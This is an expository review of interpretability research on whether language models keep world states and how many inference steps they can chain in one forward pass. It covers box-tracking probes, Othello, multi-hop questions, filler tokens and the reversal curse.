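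- **Local probes** had to say only whether the object was in the box that the question asks about. The right answer is yes for the peach, the watch and the apple.
- **Mention probes** had to say whether the text had mentioned the object at all. The right answer is yes for nine objects, including the jar.

A probe that always answered "absent" would be right about most of the 100 objects. The researchers therefore also calculated *non-trivial accuracy*, which counts only the objects that the text mentions. This stayed below 0.3 for the global probes at every layer but reached nearly 0.9 for the local ones. The mention probes also did well, so the activations recorded which objects had been mentioned but not where they all were. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. A list of nine objects and their boxes would need only 27 bits, so lack of space can't explain the global probes'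 low accuracy.

The two figures make the gap look larger than it is, because random guessing would score about 0.12 with eight possible answers and 0.5 with two. In the example, a local probe that classified every object as absent from the box would be correct for six of the nine. The local probes did better than that, but they found only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they classified as present were actually there.

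CodeLlama was also bad at the task. It named exactly the right objects only 13% of the time when one step had changed the box in question and the box was not empty. Llama 3.1 was right 29% of the time when empty boxes were included, but 91% if the prompt began with two solved examples. The researchers trained their probes without such examples. A model that often gets the contents of one box wrong is unlikely to represent all seven correctly. Probing Llama with the solved examples in the prompt would therefore be a fairer test of what models can do.

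A model could also spread its record of the world state over the text rather than collect it at the last token. To check this, Tang and colleagues probed the activations at the box number in each sentence that changed something. After the watch goes into Box 1, for example, a running record at that position should include the peach. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they reported were in the box. The figures for Llama were 51% and 15%. These results make a running record unlikely in these models, although the researchers tested only the last layer at these positions.

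Once the model knows the question, it seems to combine the relevant sentences in parallel rather than go through the changes in order. If it handled one change per layer or group of layers, the original contents of Box 1 should be readable first, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. The probes found that the earlier states were not easier to read in earlier layers.

### How a model looks back, and how it removes an object

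Work on unchanging descriptions had already revealed how models find an object, a mechanism called *look-back*. The model marks things by the order in which they appear and later follows these marks. To complete "Box 1 contains the" with *peach*, four groups of attention units work one after another:

1. In the opening description, units at *Box 1* record the position of the peach in the list.
2. At *Box 1* in the question, other units find the earlier mention of the box and copy that position.
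3. At the final *the*, units fetch the position from the box number.
4. In later layers, units attend to the object at that position and make *peach* more likely.

jackransome, in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, describes an experiment by Prakash and colleagues that supports this account. They used two stories that differed only in the order of the two characters. They copied the vector at the end of one story to the end of the other, over a certain range of layers. The model then answered with the other character's drink instead of coffee. The vector must have referred to a position in the story, because a copy of the drink itself would have left the answer unchanged.

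Tang and colleagues found that the model handles the sentence about the watch similarly. It uses partly different attention units, but they pass on positions in the same subspace. So when asked, the model seems to follow one reference to the peach and another to the watch, rather than adding the watch to a list for Box 1 beforehand.

Removing an object is harder for the model to handle, because the sentence about removing the jar also makes the word "jar" more prominent. The researchers found that the model attaches a *removal tag* to the object, which later makes the model less likely to name it. They could read the removal at both the object's word and the box number, but the model named the object again only when they erased this information at the object's word. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the jar as gone without specifying a box. This isn't a problem in the original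 task, which never has more than one jar.

The researchers used this to predict three situations in which the models would fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone from every box.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
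| The text removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the failures. It corrected a smaller share in the third, where the model also has to account for the order of events. The larger model almost never failed in that situation, so it must have some way of overriding the tag.

These failures are good evidence against the idea that the model keeps a full world state. A model that represented the contents of each box would not omit the pill in Box 3 after somebody took one out of Box 0.

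### Why the board and the boxes might differ

The Othello model has to predict a legal move at every token, and the legal moves depend on the board. In a story about objects in boxes, the contents matter little for predicting the next word until the question comes, and then only one box matters. Training would plausibly favour keeping track of the whole board in Othello, but not the contents of every box in the story.

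Tang and colleagues suggest that another reason is that their texts name every object they move. A model can therefore find the apple by finding the last sentence that mentions it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking problems by how their updates interact. In the easiest class, no update overwrites anything. In the next, an update gives something a definite new value, as a sentence that moves the apple to Box 1 does. In the hardest class, the new state can depend on the old one in any way. An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes is harder than the ones Tang and colleagues used because it doesn't name the objects.

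*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models trained to follow such rearrangements. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups, and somebody swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The ball goes to cup 2, cup 3, cup 1 and back to cup 2. Instead of following each move, a model can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement, which takes the ball from cup 1 to cup 3, and at the same time combine the last two into another, which takes it from cup 3 to cup 2. It then combines the two results. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and eight swaps would take three rounds. Some models first worked out whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers, and used rounds like these for the rest.

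These models build up the state over several layers, which the models in the box task did not appear to do. This fits the idea that models compute a state when training requires it and there is no easier way to get the answer. But the Othello and swapping models each learned a single task, while Tang and colleagues studied general-purpose models, and that difference could also explain the results. To separate the two explanations, one could train identical networks on box stories, some with questions after every sentence and others with one question at the end, and compare global probes on them.

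A guessing game is a more extreme example of a state that a model doesn't need to keep, since it can give a plausible first reply without choosing a number. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100. It told them the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and then higher than 70, so it apparently never settled on one. Some other models no longer fail this particular test.

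### Squares that the next move does not need

Even in Othello, some discs could change colour without changing which moves are legal. If models represented only what they use to predict the next token, the colours of these discs should be missing from the activations.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that they are present but harder to read. Linear probes did worse on the unneeded squares at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but they still did better than chance. The researchers distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at some position:

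- In *direct learning*, the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- In *pre-caching*, it helps with later tokens, because attention at later positions can retrieve it.
- In *circuit sharing*, the feature is useful at other positions. The model applies the same weights everywhere, so the feature also appears where it has no use.

They divided each training step into these three parts and estimated how far each moved the model towards its final representation of a square. For unneeded squares, the effect of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. Pre-caching had a small positive effect (0.6 to 3.1), and circuit sharing apparently had the largest (2.9 to 9.9).

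In another experiment, small models were trained on children's stories and prevented from pre-caching, which means preparing information for later text. Their average prediction loss rose from about 2.5 to 3.3, but probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features did almost as well as before. This means the models had been preparing something other than simple grammar.

The explanation based on need therefore has to allow for features that appear where the next token doesn't require them, if they are useful often enough somewhere in training. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) makes the related argument that a model may learn to infer a hidden variable because its value helps to predict the text. But if several accounts of the hidden process fit the training data equally well, the data can't determine which one the model learns.

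In principle, pre-caching and circuit sharing could also produce a full world state for box stories. But pre-caching would help little, because the model can still attend to the original sentences when the question comes. Circuit sharing would require other texts in which the model had to know what was in every box at once. Texts that would encourage either are probably rare in ordinary training data.

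### Good predictions without a coherent map

A model's activations can also contain a readable world state that its predictions don't consistently follow. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns have 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Predicting legal moves is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

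"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests. The *compression* test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model recognises which continuations are possible after one but not the other. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

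Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained some on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after altering street lengths to mimic varying traffic, and others on random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
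| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, since no model was perfect. All three models scored very well on the usual measures, but none reliably treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. A map reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much better map.

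The researchers tested the models with detours, replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The model trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99% of the time without detours, 69% when 1% of its turns were replaced, and 8% when 10% were replaced. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

The training data may explain some of the low scores. A model trained only on shortest routes was never trained to continue after a wrong turn, so its low scores don't necessarily mean that its map is wrong. Results from Othello partly support this explanation. A model trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed immediately after detours. Li and colleagues got their best results from random games, so this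 criticism largely doesn't apply to those results. But the two Othello models had scored about equally on the usual measures, so those measures failed to detect an important difference.

Rofin and colleagues offer a second reply, that Othello models do have a world model, but it represents the squares that affect the next move more reliably than the others. This would explain why the models tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, as later work by Vafa and others found.

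Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model allows the same further statements after different sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. GPT-4 could evidently work out who sat where when asked, without basing its other judgements on the same arrangement. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers tested only their outputs, so the arrangement could have been in the activations without controlling those judgements.

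## How many steps of inference fit in one forward pass

Unless a model can write down intermediate steps, any conclusion it works out when asked must be finished by its last layer. Researchers test how many steps it can chain by asking questions that require several facts in a row and accepting only an immediate answer. When a model was asked about the legs of the animal that spins webs, swapping *spider* for *ant* in its activations changed its answer, so models can pass through at least one unstated step. The number of steps they appear to chain depends on the model and on whether the questions really require every step.

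### Two look-ups in the right order

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *Austin*. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features that led to this answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together, the two groups made *Austin* likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered *Sacramento*. They also found a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the forward pass contained both an inference and a simple association.

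The inference works only if the model looks up the state before the capital. Suppose a model with 32 layers finds the state for a city in layers 8 to 10 and the capital for a state in layers 15 to 18. *Texas* is then in the residual stream in time for the second look-up. If the order were reversed, *Texas* would appear only after the layers that could supply its capital had run.

*Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, suggests that models often find the bridge entity too late in the forward pass to use the second fact, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Biran and colleagues located the bridge entity in early layers and the second look-up in later ones. For questions that models had answered wrongly, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This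 corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases the model had both facts and needed only another chance to use the second after finding the bridge entity.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) tested whether the same order holds for longer chains. They copied an activation into an unrelated prompt, let the model continue it, and checked whether the continuation named one of the entities in the chain. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly.

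| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the last token of the subject | Final answer, at the last token of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The bridge entity comes well before the answer in two-step questions, but the answer comes first in four-step questions. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many things associated with the question, at several positions at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They compare the early answer to an intuition and find that it has more influence in weaker models and on longer questions.

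This is good evidence against a strict rule that each inference step takes the next few layers. But it is not evidence that models chain facts in some other order, because an answer at layer 4 cannot depend on a bridge entity computed at layer 6. The model may have predicted the answer from the wording, or the bridge entity may have been present earlier in a form that the method could not read. The study covered only Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J.

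### Right answers without the inference

Test scores are hard to interpret because a model can guess the answer to a multi-step question without working through the steps. For example, a model might be asked, "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Many texts mention both the song and Yoko Ono, so the model can name her without first identifying John Lennon. A model can also score well by guessing a common answer of the right type, such as "English" when the question asks for a language.

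The question set that Liu and colleagues used probably contains many such shortcuts. When Llama 3 8B knew every fact a question required, it answered 59% of two-step questions correctly, 41% of three-step questions and 41% of four-step questions. If the model had been chaining facts, its accuracy should have dropped again at the fourth step, although the questions of different lengths also differ in other ways.

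One control is to remove every question whose first and last items appear together in training text. This is difficult because developers rarely publish their training data and the datasets are enormous. The control may also miss texts that connect the two items under other names.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine the facts. The researchers then asked the same kind of question about the other 243 chains. All four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than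 chance without written steps.

The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but this didn't help. Training the model to have the bridge entity in its activations at layer 10 didn't help either.

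But the models did combine invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and they could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After training on the sentence "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It can't have memorised this answer, so the result is firm evidence of latent two-step reasoning. It also shows that the failures with two invented facts don't reflect a general inability to reason this way.

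### What the second step needs

In the Kevin example, the new fact comes first and the familiar one second. Experiments on small models suggest the reverse order would be harder.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts and on two-step questions that combined some of them. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other two-step questions. Later, it could also use a fact it had seen only on its own, but only as the first step. It never learned to use a fact as the second step unless training had used it there, even if the fact had served as a first step. A model can therefore be able to use a fact in one step and not in the other, much as it may be able to recall a fact in one direction and not in reverse.

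The bridge entity was readable long before the model could use it. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens recovered it in 92% of cases for facts used in the two-step training questions. When the model began to reason, its vectors for the same bridge entity, reached from different starting points, became more similar. Later layers may be able to look up a fact about an entity only when the entity arrives in a form they can use. This is another reason for caution with probes, since finding a bridge entity in the activations does not show that the model can use it in the next step.

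In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. The researchers then added texts that combined two facts about some of the people, in nine formats. With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-step questions about these people that it had not seen in its final stage of training. Accuracy on two-step questions about everyone else stayed at 1–2% with every format, as did accuracy on three-step questions about both groups.

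The added texts helped on their own only if they left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did. Texts that named the friend made no difference unless the researchers mixed them with the other kind. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added texts taught the model associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts, which would mean that even the 76% is partly recall.

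They conclude that a model can combine facts about someone only after training on texts that combine facts about that person. The Kevin example suggests a narrower condition, because Kevin was as new to the model as any of the invented people, but Python was already familiar. In the biographies, people without the added texts also had friends without them, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the person in the question from that of the bridge entity. Together with the results of Ye and colleagues, the Kevin example seems to show that the bridge entity matters more, and that a model can continue from an entity if training has often required it to do so.

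Models need a lot of training to combine two facts, even when the prompt states both and nothing has to be retrieved from the weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would give 33%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, the score expected from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Smaller models stayed within five percentage points of guessing, although they all answered at least 99% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the year directly. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the larger models lost most of their advantage. Llama 3 8B, which did combine facts from one prompt, had trained on many times more text.

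### Chains of two, three and four facts

Larger models do much better on facts from their weights. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, whose experiments Brauer and colleagues extended to open models, tested a range of models on questions that link unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but there is little reason for a text to mention the two together. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by the year of the award, and then ask for another fact about that state or person.

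Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Missing facts don't explain the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single steps right and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones without written reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. This makes Llama 3 8B's 41% on Liu and colleagues' four-step questions look very doubtful as evidence of four-step inference. Shortcuts most likely explain the difference.

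Gemini answered 60% of two-step questions correctly, and each of these requires one join between facts. If every further join also succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would answer 36% of three-step questions (0.6 × 0.6) and about 22% of four-step questions. It actually answered 34% of three-step questions, but its score on four-step questions was near chance. The model may not have had enough layers for four steps, although the four-step questions could also have been harder for other reasons.

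Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. To keep reasoning from affecting its scores, Greenblatt started the model's answer for it, limited responses to 20 tokens, and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the interface reporting it. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the results at slightly under 10%, partly because hidden reasoning should have raised the four-step scores too.

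Familiar facts were easier for some models to chain. Claude Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used only elements and US states, though Gemini's fell slightly. Independent facts are even easier to combine. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that in 2026 models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded in all 128 attempts. On similar sums of an atomic number and an age, they scored 92% and 85%. A model can look up both numbers in the same layers and then add them, whereas in a chain it needs the first result before it can start the second look-up.

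### Filler tokens

Gemini's scores of 60% and 34% also depended on filler text. Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, with filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

These *filler tokens* add no information, but every layer also runs at their positions, and the answer position can use the results through attention. This allows more computation without adding layers. As with the Othello board, later positions can use a result only in layers above the one that computed it, so filler probably helps by letting the model repeat look-ups or do several at once, rather than by lengthening the chain of steps it can follow.

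Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72% when the model had to recall one number and add another to it, and from 31% to 61% on chains of equations that the prompt supplied in full. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because activations there can't depend on a later question.

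For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler positions and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

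To check that the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They replaced what attention reads from the filler positions of one question with the corresponding values from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. The filler positions affect the answer, but the model also receives the original fact by other routes.

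When DeepSeek wrote out its working on the equations, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in the same order across layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. This supports the view that filler widens a single pass and does not replace a chain of thought.

The intermediate values were also easy to find without labelled examples. Brauer and colleagues listed the words and numbers that the logit lens ranked highest at the filler positions and gave the list to another language model, which picked out the right value in 82–94% of cases. For claim A, this means researchers can detect facts that a model computes on demand, once it has computed them. However, these tasks had clean intermediate values, and a less orderly inference might be harder to read.

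### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. Subramani told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Several questions lead to the same answer in more or fewer steps. In each of them, the model has to work out which inventor gave a capital city's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

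| How the question identifies the capital | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, for the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, for the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol. The upper end is less certain. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might recognise the airport without working out the river. And since most surnames have between four and nine letters, a guess would be right about one time in six, which is close to Astra's score on the longest version. Astra's success on another question is harder to attribute to shortcuts or guessing. That question goes from a flag to a country, to its national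 drink, to the grain in the drink, to a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain. Astra was right every time and Sol 5% of the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra made no mistakes on a look-up task with chains of up to ten steps, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This score isn't comparable with those from other tests if the prompt supplies the entries to look up. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, followed three-step chains perfectly when Greenblatt put a table for each step in the prompt and repeated the prompt several times.

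One possible reason for the improvement is a change in architecture. Raschka explains that a *looped transformer* runs its activations through the same layers more than once. For example, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B uses its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers of computation. Looping would help with the problem that Biran and colleagues found, because if the model identifies the bridge entity too late in the first pass, the layers that hold the second fact run again in the next pass. Subramani also suggests this explanation.

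News reports say that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks looping is likely but credits better training and data for most of Astra's abilities. GPT-4 could hardly chain two facts, and doubling its depth would not obviously be enough to chain four or five. If the statement about depth is right, most of the gain would then have to come from better use of the available layers, whether or not Astra is looped.

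Researchers have also measured reasoning without written steps by how long the same tasks take people. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) estimates the length of task that a model completes with 50% success. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a horizon of 8 minutes to an hour. But Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones with longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours.

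The time a person needs for a task can't be converted directly into a number of inference steps. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the chains that Astra fails. Chains of facts are unusually hard for a single pass because each step must wait for the previous one to finish. By contrast, much of the work in a task that takes people half an hour may be work that a model can do in parallel.

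### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, however it is trained. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The components may include gates that check whether most of their inputs are on.

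The cup game from the previous section exceeds this limit if there are at least five cups. If a model combines the swaps in pairs, about a thousand swaps take ten rounds and about a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but without bound, while the model has a fixed number of layers. With three or four cups, cleverer methods work at a fixed depth. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a larger class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer.

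The limit therefore assumes that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe. If the two classes were the same, a fixed-depth method for five cups would exist.

The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so it can't explain why models fail at chains of four facts. In principle, a model with a hundred layers has more than enough for four successive look-ups. The theorem doesn't explain failures at long multiplication either, because multiplication is in TC⁰. In both cases a suitable circuit exists, but the model hasn't learned it. Allen-Zhu makes the general point that whether a model can learn a circuit matters much more than whether one exists.

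Filler tokens do not remove the limit on steps of inference, because they lengthen the input without adding layers. Looping the layers would remove it only if the number of passes through them increased with the length of the text.

A model can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. In the cup game, the model can write down the positions of all five cups after every swap. Each forward pass then has to handle only one swap, and the next pass can read the result from the text. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve every problem of this kind if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

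Ward and colleagues note that before GPT-4, models improved at about the same rate with and without written reasoning. Since then, the length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning has doubled about every six months, roughly twice as fast as without it.

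## Consequences of trained facts that the model fails to draw

A forward pass can only chain facts that the prompt supplies or that training has put into the weights. Training might also put a consequence there directly, so that the model never has to derive it. Suppose a model learns the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". It follows that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. A researcher who looks for this reversed fact in the model might fail to find it for several reasons:

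- **It is not stored in the weights.** Training on the sentence changed nothing that would lead from the title to the name.
- **It is not active in this run.** The weights store the link, but the current text has not brought the name into the activations.
- **It is not derivable.** The model can't reach it even with the original sentence in the prompt and room to write out steps.

Claim B concerns only what is active in a run. But if the weights don't store a consequence and the model doesn't work it out, it can't be in the activations either.

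Researchers usually control what a model has learned by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small set of texts. If those texts are about invented people, the model can't have learned the answers to questions about them from its original training data.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for 30 facts, and after it for another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then asked the model new questions about the facts that had appeared in only one order.

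| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. A model could score zero and still have learned a weak association, so the researchers also compared probabilities. Given a description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one from the same dataset. Larger models and a larger dataset did not help.

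GPT-3 models of every size made the same inference for 97–100% of the facts when the prompt contained the sentence and three worked examples. Attention probably explains the difference. Both the name and the title come before the question, so attention can find the title in the earlier sentence and copy the name beside it, whichever came first. Training on the sentence adjusts the weights so that the name leads to the title, but the update doesn't account for having to predict the name from the title later. Berglund and colleagues call this update "myopic". The model can therefore derive the reversed fact when the sentence is in the prompt, but its weights don't store it.

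The evidence from questions about real people is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order its training data stated these facts, and GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models that weren't trained to withhold it showed a similar gap. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 fail disproportionately on reverse questions, which suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away.

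Some reversals are also invalid inferences, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "Paris is a city" does not imply that every city is Paris. This doesn't affect the main experiment, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

### One fact or two

Training models on each text backwards as well as forwards, with names kept intact, can remove the reversal curse (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). What a model is trained to predict also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps, and 0% for Llama, which is trained to predict the next word.

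A model that answers in both directions might have one representation of the fact or two separate ones. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with two training methods in which the model restores hidden words. The resulting models scored 86% and 45% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities. When training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, both scores fell to 0%. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify, from the difference between the activations for two facts, whether one fact was the reverse of the other. With one training method, the probe could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, and with the other, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity. The models seem to have learned each direction separately, although a linear probe could miss a nonlinear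 link between the two.

But a model can sometimes learn to reverse a fact without training on the reversed version. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet they raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy at reversing such facts from almost zero to 50%.

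Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer, but four numbers are enough to show the idea. Ignore the words for relations, and let each number be the score of one name as an answer when another name is in the question. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a score of 1 for Bob given Alice. No sentence fixes *x*, the score for Alice given Bob. In this setting, gradient descent tends towards the table of scores with the smallest *nuclear norm*, which roughly measures how much independent structure a table contains. For a table of four numbers it is

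√(sum of the squares + 2 × |determinant|)

If the other two scores are 0, the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* is 0, so the model stores nothing about the reverse. The identity sentences require the scores for Alice given Alice and Bob given Bob to be 1. The norm is then √(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|), which is 2.24 when *x* is 0 but only 2 when *x* is 1, so storing the reversed fact becomes the simpler solution. Whether the weights store a consequence can therefore depend on what else the model has to learn, even if the added sentences are logically empty.

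### Edited facts

*Knowledge editing* changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one question. Meng and colleagues had shown that such edits carry over to paraphrases of the question. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) asked whether they also carry over to consequences of the new answer.

Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother. The model should then change its answers about the professions of Prince's siblings, the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), and the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name). Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same. The researchers wrote such tests for several thousand edits, and counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer correctly before the edit.

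Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across all the kinds of test, depending on the model and the facts. They scored at least 87% on questions that used another name for the same person. With a method called ROME on GPT-2, accuracy was about 38% on two-step questions and 27% on logical consequences, such as inferring that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling. Putting the new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked much better, and GPT-3 averaged 78–90% with no change to its weights.

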